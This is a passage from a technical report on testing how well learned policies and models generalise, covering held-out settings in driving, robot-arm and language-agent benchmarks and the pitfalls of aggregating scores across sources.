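New seeds, like new traces from a known network, reveal whether a policy has memorised its training examples. But they don't test the policy on levels the generator can't make. For example, if a generator makes gaps of one to three tiles, a policy that has learned a single jump that clears three will cross every gap on every new seed, and the tester won't find out that it falls into a gap of four.

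The tester has to hold out a range of settings to find out whether a policy can interpolate or extrapolate. If the policy trains on gaps of one and three tiles, testing it on gaps of two measures interpolation, and testing it on gaps of four measures extrapolation. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) tests extrapolation in CoinRun, training on 500 levels and testing on harder ones. Its learned model of the game could reproduce enemies that first appeared in the harder levels, which the baseline methods failed to do.

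As with the WILDS datasets, separating difficulty from shift would take a second policy trained on the harder levels.

A good score on new seeds is evidence that the policy can play other levels from the same generator with the same settings. If it also scores well on a held-out range of a setting, that is evidence that it can play levels in that range, but neither result is evidence about how it would do in a different game.

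### ControlledShifts: holding out one end of a range

Recorded driving scenes have no generator settings, but a tester can measure a property of each scene and hold out the scenes at one end of the range. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Its models are trajectory predictors rather than policies. They use a map and past movements to predict where road users will go, and their predictions do not affect what happens next.

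Two functions define each split:

c: scene → description

f: description → {seen, unseen}

The characterisation function c determines which property the test is about, and the splitting function f determines which scenes to withhold. Training uses 70% of the data and validation uses 15%, all from seen scenes, while testing uses the remaining 15%, from unseen scenes.

| Split | What c measures | What f holds out | Change in final-position error | Change in collision rate |
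|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | A random 15% | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | Number of road users that don't affect the car's decisions | The top 15%, with these road users removed | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | How much danger the car has to anticipate | The top 15% | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | Shape of the road network | The most distinct clusters of similar networks | +13.0% | −5.4% |

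The changes are from validation to test scenes, averaged over five models. The final-position error is the distance between a road user's true final position and the closest of six predictions. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. EgoSafeShift has the smallest rise in position error of the three shifts but the largest rise in collision rate.

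The BackgroundAgents result is hard to interpret because the test scenes differ from the training scenes in two ways. They were originally more crowded, and the researchers then removed the irrelevant road users from them but not from the training scenes. This removal may also explain part of the fall in collisions.

The Environments result is better evidence of a shift. Its held-out roads are mostly long, straight corridors, which look simpler than the training roads. On these roads, error fell by 4.6% for a basic reference model that uses only the car's own past movement, but rose by 8% to 37% for the other four models. The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to the roads being harder in general.

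#### Quality and stability scores

Navarro and colleagues combine the results into two scores. For each error measure, they divide a reference error by the model's error, separately on seen and unseen scenes:

ρ = reference error / model error

score = average over measures of √(ρ_seen × ρ_unseen)

The reference for *quality* is the basic model, and the reference for *stability* is the same kind of model trained and tested on the uniform split. A score above 1 means the model did better than its reference. The next table gives the overall score, calculated as the average of the published scores for the three shifts.

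| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Basic model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The basic model is the most stable but the least accurate. Similarly, IRM reduced the drop on Py150 by doing worse on known repositories.

The stability score also doesn't isolate the effect of unseen scenes, because half of it comes from seen ones. With the uniform split, Wayformer's final-position error was 2.31 metres on validation scenes and 2.33 on test scenes. In Environments, it was 2.72 metres on known kinds of road and 2.93 on new ones. For this measure, the stability is

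√(2.31/2.72 × 2.33/2.93) ≈ 0.82

The error on seen scenes was already 18% higher than with the uniform split, and the new roads added only another 8%. Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shifts, but they trained each model only once per split, so they can't tell how much is due to chance.

Each split holds out a range or cluster of scenes from one dataset. The splits can at most measure how much accuracy a predictor loses on, for example, kinds of road layout missing from training. They do not test a new city or a new set of sensors. The first two shifts also do not separate locations, so a quiet training scene and a dangerous test scene may show the same junction.

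### Streets that the training drives had already covered

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) studied the effect of training and testing at the same locations in NAVSIMv1, a widely used driving benchmark. A policy receives sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. The score, from 0 to 100, combines safety, progress and comfort, and is zero if the plan leaves the road. In the standard split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues reduced this to 0.2% by assigning whole areas of each city to training, validation or testing.

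They then trained one version of each policy on the original training set and another on the new one, and compared the two on 7,941 scenes that were in neither set. The original version might have been trained on other drives through the streets in these scenes. The scores for DiffusionDrive and LTF are averages over three training runs per version, while DrivoR and Ego-MLP had one run each.

| Policy | Original training set | Geographic training set | Loss on the same scenes | Loss when each version uses its own test set |
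|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | −2.3 (a gain) |

Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion and can't recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points gives a rough idea of how much other differences between the training sets matter. In the last column, the two test sets contain different mixes of cities, which hid almost all of LTF's loss.

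DiffusionDrive's loss occurred mainly at places where one of the original version's training drives had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. It lost 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 points elsewhere, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The original version also predicted roads outside the cameras' view nearly as well as visible ones. The overlap between its predictions and the true road area, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for hidden parts of the map and 0.66 for visible parts. For the version trained on the geographic split, the figures were 0.48 and 0.54. Memory of the location is the most plausible explanation, since DiffusionDrive uses only the current moment's sensor data.

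#### A conflicting result from Pittsburgh

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had found no such loss. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the policy there on NAVSIMv2, a later version of the benchmark, its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In a simulator, removing two towns from training changed the score on those towns from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for the policy's performance.

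Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with other policies on NAVSIMv1. In Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive's score fell from 85.8 to 75.0 and LTF's fell from 79.4 to 68.8. Both lost less than a point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

The two studies used different policies and different tests. NAVSIMv2 adds a second stage with artificial images from positions off the recorded path, where memorizing the recorded drives may help less. On the recorded first-stage scenes alone, DiffusionDrive and LTF lost 19 and 16 points in Pittsburgh. Running DrivoR on the same scenes, with and without Pittsburgh in training, would show whether the policy or the second stage explains the disagreement. The evidence that shared locations inflate scores on recorded scenes is strong, because it covers several policies and the loss is concentrated on streets that had been in their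 training data.

NAVSIM is a poor test of reacting to traffic, even when training and test locations are kept apart. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. This version couldn't see current traffic, yet it scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, against 93.7 with cameras. The car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the driver has started to brake, and the policy plans only four seconds ahead. In Bench2Drive, a simulator with longer routes where the policy's actions affect what it sees next, replacing the camera images lowered the score from 61.0 to 34.7.

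#### Maps from known and unknown streets

In the original split of nuScenes, another driving dataset, 79.4% of the validation data overlaps geographically with the training data, according to *MapLightning* (2026). *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) proposed a split with almost no overlap. Poh and colleagues report that with this split, the map accuracy of SparseDrive, a driving model, fell from 55.1 to 22.3, and its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. The validation scenes also differ between the two splits, so differences in their difficulty may explain some of these changes.

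The effect also depends on how far the map extends. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) divides the original validation scenes by whether they overlap with the training area. For maps of 100 by 50 metres, accuracy was 90.1 inside the area and 39.3 outside it. The gap was modest for maps of 60 by 30 metres. The model uses aerial images, which are identical for every drive through a place, so it may have more to memorise than a model that uses only cameras.

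The new NAVSIMv1 split holds out areas within Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, so a good score supports claims about new streets in those cities but not about other cities. The Pittsburgh test holds out an entire city. Both tests use recorded scenes, so they measure short plans and not how well a policy recovers from its own mistakes.

### Robot arms in changed scenes

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle in a basket. Its four main suites have ten tasks each, with 50 demonstrations per task. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

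The standard test is close to a random split. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that it reuses the tasks, instructions, objects and backgrounds from training, with only tiny changes in the objects' starting positions. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports success in 1,967 of 2,000 episodes (98.35%), which leaves little room to distinguish between good policies.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, several of them variants of the same one, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The next table gives the average drop in success rate, calculated from their results, and the drops for two of the models.

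| What changes | Average drop, ten models (points) | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% before) | π0 (94.2% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle of the external camera | 62.1 | 37.4 | 78.4 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60.1 | 59.9 | 87.6 |
| Image noise and blur | 39.8 | 20.4 | 14.8 |
| Object layout | 29.7 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 15.6 | 33.2 |
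| Background textures | 23.1 | 4.7 | 15.7 |

The size of a drop depends partly on the model's inputs. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, which the first change does not move. A version without the wrist camera lost 78.5 points, compared with 37.4 for the version with it.

#### Small drops for the wrong reason

Rewording the instructions lowered success only slightly, largely because the policies made little use of them. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite with different objects. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often reached for the original object.

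The average for object layout combines scenes with extra objects and scenes in which the target object has moved. For five models, extra objects lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a great deal.

Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when an object was moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, and the newer π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. In some cases the arm reached for an object that was no longer in the scene. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high LIBERO scores largely reflect memorisation. The training data encourage this because objects always appear in nearly the same place, so a policy can succeed without locating them. The failures don't rule out that the same models could learn to locate objects from more varied demonstrations.

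#### What remains unchanged

*APT* (2026) notes that none of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus alters what the robot has to do. LIBERO-PRO includes a harder test in which the instruction names another object from the same scene, which makes a new task. A high score on LIBERO-Plus is therefore evidence that a policy can still do its known tasks when one of the seven aspects changes in this simulator, but it gives little evidence about new tasks or real robots. Drops in score also reflect any extra difficulty the changes add, since a blurred image would be harder even for a policy trained on blurred images.

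A more recent policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO episodes and 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus episodes, without further training. It did only slightly better than the best of the ten earlier models on reworded instructions (83.9% against 83.6%) and changed layouts (79.1% against 77.1%). *RoboSeed* ran each variant only once, so these rates do not show how reliably the policy handles any particular variant.

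### Language-model agents in other environments

A language-model agent is a policy that acts through text, for example by issuing search queries or choosing items on a web page. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) distinguishes new tasks in a known environment from new environments, which may have different states, actions and rules. To test agents in new environments, the paper trains them on one environment at a time and tests them on the others, because few suitable environments are public.

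Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used the same design with five environments:

- *WebShop*: finding and buying products on a simulated shopping site
- *SearchQA*: answering questions with a search engine
- *TextCraft*: crafting items in a text version of Minecraft
- *ALFWorld*: doing household tasks in a text simulation
- *BabyAI*: following instructions in a grid of rooms

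Two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the larger model's scores before training and the change in points after training in each environment. Bold figures are for the training environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change, held-out environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
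| No training (score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Five of the 20 held-out results were losses. The largest held-out gain was on WebShop, by an agent trained in SearchQA. Both environments require the agent to search and pick out the relevant results, so WebShop is a less distant test for an agent trained in SearchQA than for one trained in ALFWorld.

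Xi and colleagues attribute the 18.3-point loss on WebShop to BabyAI's listing of the available actions at every step. They argue that the agent came to depend on the list and then chose invalid actions elsewhere. But the smaller model trained in the same environment improved on WebShop, from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation unless it affects only the larger model. Each score averages eight attempts per task, which reduces the noise in testing but does not measure how much results would vary across training runs.

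#### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi and colleagues also held out tasks by difficulty within each environment. They classified tasks as easy or hard by how often the larger model solved them before training. On hard WebShop tasks, this model scored 17.4 before training, 77.5 after training on only easy tasks and 81.4 after training on hard ones. Training on easy tasks instead of hard ones therefore lowered the score by about 4 points, which shows that the agent learned most of what the hard tasks required from the easy ones. This result covers only harder tasks on the same shopping site. A CoinRun test with harder levels needs the same comparison between training on easy and hard levels.

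Training in more environments did not always improve performance in new ones. The larger model scored 38.3 on WebShop after training in TextCraft, but only 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. Training on a mixture of all five environments gave consistently strong results in them, but left none of the five for a held-out test.

#### Earlier exposure

"Held out" here means absent from the reinforcement learning. All five environments were public before Qwen2.5 appeared in 2024, so its pretraining data may include their descriptions, code or example solutions. The study's main text reports no check for this. Subtracting the model's scores from before reinforcement learning removes what it could already do from the gains, but doesn't show whether earlier exposure made it easier to transfer a skill from one environment to another. An environment newer than the pretraining data would avoid the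 problem.

The results support the claim that training small Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning in one of these environments usually improves their performance in the others modestly, but sometimes greatly reduces it. The results may not apply to the much stronger models of 2026.

For a coding agent, the corresponding unit to hold out would be the repository, as in Py150. A tester could train the agent on tasks from some repositories and test it on tasks from others. If the pretraining data included the test repositories, the result would still show whether the reinforcement learning transfers to code outside the training tasks, but not how well the agent handles code it has never seen.

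## Why scores per source differ from the average

When Xi and colleagues tested their larger language-model agent in held-out environments, its score rose by 3.4 points on average, but individual results ranged from a gain of 18.5 points to a loss of 18.3. Someone choosing an agent for one of those environments needs the individual results, but benchmarks with many sources tend to report one overall number. Different ways of calculating that number can rank different policies first.

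### Six summaries of the same scores

Let D be the number of sources, n_d the number of test examples from source d, and S_d the policy's score on that source. B_d is the score of a baseline, such as a hand-written rule, and r_d is the policy's rank among all the policies tested on source d.

| Summary | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | Σ n_d S_d / Σ n_d | Failures on small sources |
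| Per-source average | (1/D) Σ S_d | Failures that good scores elsewhere offset, and how common each source is |
| Worst source | min S_d | All the other sources, and whether the worst one is hard for every policy |
| Low quantile | The ⌈αD⌉-th lowest S_d | How bad the scores below it are |
| Average rank | (1/D) Σ r_d | The size of the differences between policies |
| Score relative to a baseline | (1/D) Σ (S_d − B_d) | The policy's absolute level, and weaknesses that it shares with the baseline |

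The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With α = 0.1 and 100 sources, the low quantile is the tenth-lowest score, so the nine scores below it could be much lower without changing it. With ten sources or fewer, it is the lowest score.

A policy's rank is 1 plus the number of policies that score higher plus half the number that tie with it. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) points out that this makes a policy's average rank depend on every other policy in the comparison.

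### Sources of different sizes

Suppose model A is right on 90% of 900 examples from one source and 40% of 100 examples from another, while model B is right on 86% and 70% of the same examples.

| | Source 1 (900 examples) | Source 2 (100 examples) | Pooled average | Per-source average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | **85.0** | 65 |
| Model B | 86 | 70 | 84.4 | **78** |

Model A wins by 0.6 points when every example counts equally and loses by 13 points when every source does. The gap between the two averages has a simple form:

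pooled average − per-source average = Cov(n_d, S_d) / n̄

Here n̄ is the mean number of examples per source, and the covariance is taken over the sources. For model A, the covariance is 10,000 and n̄ is 500, so the two averages differ by 10,000/500 = 20, which is the difference between 85 and 65. The two averages are equal if large sources are no easier or harder for the model than small ones.

Which average to use depends on where future examples will come from. The pooled average estimates accuracy on future examples if the sources keep their present shares. Model A leads by 4 points on the first source and trails by 30 on the second, so it is the better choice only if the second source supplies less than 4/34, or about 12%, of the examples. The shares in a test set often reflect how easy the examples were to collect, and then they are a poor guide to the shares in deployment. The per-source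 average is the natural estimate for a new source if the tested sources are a fair sample of those the model might be used on.

### Differences that cancel

Even when every source has equal weight, a gain on one can offset a loss on another. For example, two learned policies from ABRBench, the streaming benchmarks that Luo and colleagues built, have almost the same average over the five 3G test sets. Luo and colleagues publish scores for each set but no averages, so the last three rows were calculated from their results for this report.

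| Trace set | NetLLM | Pensieve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC-16 | 21.9 | 34.5 | −12.6 |
| FCC-18 | 141.9 | 134.4 | +7.5 |
| Oboe | 97.4 | 90.9 | +6.5 |
| Puffer-21 | 37.6 | 38.9 | −1.4 |
| Puffer-22 | 33.7 | 35.2 | −1.5 |
| Average, each set counted once | 66.5 | 66.8 | −0.3 |
| Average, each trace counted once | 69.4 | 68.9 | +0.5 |
| Average, FCC sets merged and Puffer sets merged | 71.6 | 70.8 | +0.8 |

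The policies differ by 5.9 points on a typical set, about twenty times the difference between their averages. On FCC-16, NetLLM ranks last of the eight policies.

Which policy ranks first also depends on how the sets are weighted. FCC-16 has 69 traces and the other sets have 100 each, so weighting every trace equally gives less weight to NetLLM's worst set and puts NetLLM ahead. The last row treats the two FCC sets as one source and the two Puffer sets as another, which also puts NetLLM ahead. These margins are too small to justify choosing either policy by its average, but the scores for the separate sets are a clear reason to avoid NetLLM on networks like those in FCC-16.

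Choosing how to group related sources also sets their weights in the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives a simple example in which one model scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four datasets and another scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, so they tie. If the first two datasets are merged into one, the second model wins two of the three comparisons, and if the last two are merged instead, the first model does. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) uses descriptions of the benchmarks to weight them, so that a group of similar ones need not dominate the overall comparison.

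### Scores on different scales

An average also loses its meaning if the sources use different scales. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) gives the example of two datasets with typical squared errors of about 0.1 and 100. The first dataset hardly affects a plain average.

The three held-out trace sets in ABRBench have different score scales. HSR belongs to the 3G benchmark, while Ghent and Lab belong to the 4G+ benchmark, which has higher bitrates and a larger penalty for stalling. Playing the top bitrate throughout without a stall would earn 49 × 4.3 = 210.7 points on HSR and 49 × 40 = 1,960 on each of the other two.

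| Policy | HSR | Ghent | Lab | Plain average | Standardised average | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 142.2 | 1,023.6 | 1,561.2 | 909.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| RobustMPC | 122.4 | 1,075.2 | 1,527.8 | 908.5 | −0.05 | 4.0 |

The average ranks come from Luo and colleagues, and the other two averages were calculated for this report from their scores. The two policies are equally good by the plain average, although RobustMPC ranks last of eight on HSR. The best and worst policies are 20 points apart on HSR, 509 on Ghent and 629 on Lab, so a policy's HSR result can change its average across the three sources by less than 7 points.

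The standardised average follows a method from *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of tabular data. For each source, the tester subtracts the mean score of all the policies from each policy's score and divides by their standard deviation. The tester then averages each policy's results over the sources. SABR is one standard deviation above the average policy, and RobustMPC is about average. Unlike ranks, standardised scores preserve the relative size of the gaps on each source. They still depend on which policies are compared, because one very bad policy would raise the standard deviation and bring the others' standardised scores closer together.

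### What average rank rewards

Average rank also solves the problem of scale, but it discards the size of the differences between scores. On Puffer-21, RobustMPC scores 34.1 and ranks sixth, while Comyco scores −4.1 and ranks seventh. Comyco could gain 38 points there without changing its average rank of 4.8. When many policies are compared, those with nearly identical scores can be several ranks apart. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* notes that the gap between first and fifth place often matters, while the gap between 21st and 25th is typically negligible.

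Including a third policy can also change how two others compare on average rank, even though their own results stay the same. NetLLM has a better average rank than Comyco on the five 3G test sets, 4.6 against 4.8, but they tie at 3.8 if we remove SABR from the comparison. SABR beats both policies on four sets and only Comyco on Puffer-21, so removing it improves Comyco's rank on all five sets and NetLLM's on only four.

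In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) tested how aggregate measures rank models by adding imaginary models to the leaderboard of TabArena, a benchmark with 27 models and 51 tabular datasets. A model that ranked sixth on every dataset came first overall, both by average rank and by Elo, a rating calculated from pairwise wins. A model that ranked first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest missed the top ten on four of the five main measures. The arithmetic of ranks explains this, because a model that always comes either first or last among 28 has to come first on 81% of the datasets to reach an average rank of 6.

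One proposed measure is the number of datasets on which a model is irreplaceable, meaning that it has the lowest average error and is significantly better than every other model in a statistical test. Nine of the 27 models are irreplaceable on at least one dataset. RealMLP, which led the leaderboard when TabArena first appeared, is not irreplaceable on any. It matches the best model on only two datasets, but it rarely does badly.

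Rewarding consistency is reasonable when choosing one policy to use everywhere, and Tschalzev and colleagues agree that the usual summaries suit this purpose. A company that can run a different policy on each network should instead look at which policies win on each source. Tschalzev and colleagues acknowledge that the count of irreplaceable models also has a weakness, because the test may miss a real difference between models when there is too little data.

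### Class balance at a fixed threshold

A classifier's score can differ between sources even if its success rate on each kind of example stays the same. Suppose two classifiers predict whether a video will stall. The sensitive one catches 90% of the stalls and correctly labels 80% of the videos that play smoothly. The cautious one catches 70% of the stalls and correctly labels 95% of the smooth videos. Both have these rates on two networks, one where half the videos stall and one where a tenth do.

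| Videos that stall | Accuracy, sensitive | Accuracy, cautious | F1, sensitive | F1, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **85.0%** | 82.5% | **0.86** | 0.80 |
| 10% | 81.0% | **92.5%** | 0.49 | **0.65** |

On the network with few stalls, the sensitive classifier becomes less accurate and the cautious one becomes more accurate, so the cautious one now ranks higher. The sensitive classifier's F1 score also falls by almost half, because most of its alarms are now false. It is the more accurate of the two only where more than 43% of videos stall.

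A new source can also shift the classifier's outputs. If the outputs are all lower on a new network, the classifier may rank the videos as well as before but catch far fewer stalls at the old threshold. Class balance and shifted outputs could both contribute to results like those of Hinduja and colleagues, whose model ranked images from an unseen dataset well but had a low F1 score at a fixed threshold.

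To distinguish these cases, the tester should report the share of positive examples on each source, the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly, and the AUC. If only the share of positive examples differs from the training sources, class balance explains the change in accuracy. If the AUC stays about the same but the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly move in opposite directions, the threshold no longer suits the source. In either case, lower accuracy is a real loss if the deployed classifier will keep that threshold.

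### Source difficulty

Some sources are harder for every policy, so raw scores reflect both the source's difficulty and the policy's weaknesses. In *ReForge*, for example, Pensieve scored worst on the Norwegian 3G set, but its score there was only 0.62 points per chunk below the best possible, compared with 3.03 on Lumos 5G. Someone looking only at the worst score would focus on the Norwegian set, although Pensieve had almost five times as much room to improve on Lumos 5G.

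When nobody knows the best possible score, testers compare the policy with a baseline. The ratio of the two scores can be meaningless if scores can be zero or negative. On Puffer-21, Pensieve scored 38.9 and the buffer-based rule scored −6.1, so their ratio is −6.4, which has no sensible interpretation. Subtracting the baseline's score avoids this problem, but the difference still depends on the source's scale, so testers should not average differences from the 3G and 4G+ benchmarks.

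The choice of baseline can also decide the result. On HSR, Pensieve looked good compared with RobustMPC but poor compared with the buffer-based rule. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of data from wearable devices, checks for this by recalculating the scores with three reference models for each type of task. Every combination gave the same best model and the same top three. The paper also reports average rank, which needs no reference model.

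Difficulty distorts comparisons most when policies are tested on different sources. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* describes a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets, and another with 0.8 on each. The second model has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.6, but if the first model's developers leave out its 0, its average rises to 0.9 and it takes the lead. The simplest remedy is to compare policies only on sources that all of them were tested on. *Balance of Benchmarks* describes a statistical alternative, used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together from an incomplete table of scores.

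### Failures inside a source

Each source's score is itself an average, so it can hide groups of examples within the source on which models perform differently. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (NeurIPS 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method for finding such groups. It starts from test sets that show accuracy on the line, where models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and searches for a subset where models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

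The procedure has four steps.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same training sources, measure their ID accuracy, and record which OOD examples each model gets right.
2. Divide the models at random into groups of 60%, 20% and 20%.
3. With the largest group, search for a subset of OOD examples on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with ID accuracy.
4. Choose the settings of the search with the second group, and measure the final correlation with the third.

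For the search, every OOD example j gets a weight s_j between 0 and 1. Let Z_ij be 1 if model i gets example j right and 0 if not. The accuracy of model i on the weighted subset is

a_i(s) = Σ_j s_j Z_ij / Σ_j s_j

and OODSelect looks for the weights that minimise

corr(ID accuracy, a(s)) + λ (S − Σ_j s_j)²

The correlation is calculated across the models. S is the intended size of the subset. The second term penalises any other size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers transform the accuracies before calculating the correlation so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more.

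The method was applied to three datasets from DomainBed, two from WILDS and a collection of chest X-rays. The X-ray models were trained on four public datasets to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested out of distribution on a fifth, from a single institution. For each test set, the table gives the largest subset whose correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| OOD test set | Images or comments | Share in the subset | Correlation, whole set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest examples |
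|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments, one group | 52,823 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 2,656 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita, one camera | 6,122 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
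| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

(The last column uses the examples that the models most often got wrong, in a subset of the same size.)

Every test set contains a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse. For the chest X-rays, comparing this subset with patients' records showed that models that did better overall did worse on patients with disorders of the lining around the lungs and on patients whose central chest area was enlarged. In Terra Incognita, the subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the remaining photos looked more like the training photos, with the animal in the centre in daylight.

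#### Can the search manufacture the effect?

A search over thousands of examples can easily produce a negative correlation from noise. If a coin toss decided whether each of 100 models got each of 2,000 examples right, the models with higher ID accuracy would happen to do slightly worse on about half the examples, with a typical correlation of −0.08. Averaging accuracy over those 1,000 examples would cancel much of the random variation but not the small negative correlations, so accuracy on the subset would correlate with ID accuracy at about −0.93.

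That correlation would disappear on a new set of models, because their coin tosses are unrelated to the old ones. The researchers therefore calculated the final correlation only on models not used in the selection. As a stricter check, they selected a subset of chest X-rays using some families of network and tested it on others. The correlation was weaker but still negative, whereas on random subsets of the same size it stayed strongly positive. Selected subsets of different sizes also shared more examples than expected by chance.

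The researchers also checked whether OODSelect simply finds hard examples. If it did, the examples that models most often get wrong should give correlations similar to those for the selected subsets. On CivilComments, the chest X-rays and both Camelyon17 hospitals, the hardest examples gave clearly positive correlations at the sizes in the table. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, they gave −0.23 and −0.22, compared with −0.33 and −0.40 for the selected subsets. With standard errors of 0.15 to 0.18, these differences are too small to rule out difficulty as the explanation. The researchers describe the correlation for the hardest examples as near zero and rarely negative, but it reached −0.44 for one size of X-ray subset. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays it was exactly zero, probably because every model got all of them wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate.

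*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, uses a different test for the same problem. It compares how far nine models' scores fall on its images with how far they fall on 1,000 random samples of hard images from an ordinary photo collection. If the pattern of drops across models is outside the range seen in those samples, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain it.

A few unusual models can also determine an ordinary correlation. The researchers say that their conclusions do not change with rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers. That holds for five of the seven test sets in the table, but the rank correlation in the subset is positive for the PACS sketches and the fifth Camelyon17 hospital.

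These controls rule out chance in the choice of models for most of the test sets, but they don't establish that shortcuts cause the effect. Wrong labels would also produce a negative correlation on new models, because better models more often predict the true answer and are then marked wrong. In a two-class task, the subset could also contain too many examples of one class, if models with higher ID accuracy chose the other class more often. The researchers checked the class balance for the chest X-rays and found almost no difference, with 39% normal images in the subset and 38% in the whole set.

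#### How large is the hidden failure?

The size of a subset can exaggerate how many examples are affected. Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples. Better models do worse on 100 of them and better on 300, and every model gets the other 600 right. A subset made up of the 100 and the 600 would contain 70% of the data and show a strongly negative correlation, although only the 100 cause it. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy better models lose.

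*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The upper figure appears to refer to the chest X-ray subset. The correlation of −0.46 in that subset means that better models tended to do worse there, but the best model could still be far from the worst. The preprint says that accuracy on the line "is often" an artefact of combining different examples, while the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings says only that it "can be".

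The evidence supports a limited use of OODSelect. A tester can use it to find where a source's average might be misleading, then describe the affected group, such as patients with a particular condition, and test the models on new examples from that group. The new examples are necessary because OODSelect holds out models but not examples. The method also takes a lot of computation, as the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset.

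### The case for one headline number

A company that can deploy only one policy has to weigh the sources against each other, and if it doesn't decide how in advance, it will do so informally after seeing the scores. Fixing the headline number in advance also limits selective reporting. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) compares four ways of ranking methods: by mean, median, mean rank and number of wins. Researchers who choose among these after seeing the results can pick the one that favours their own method.

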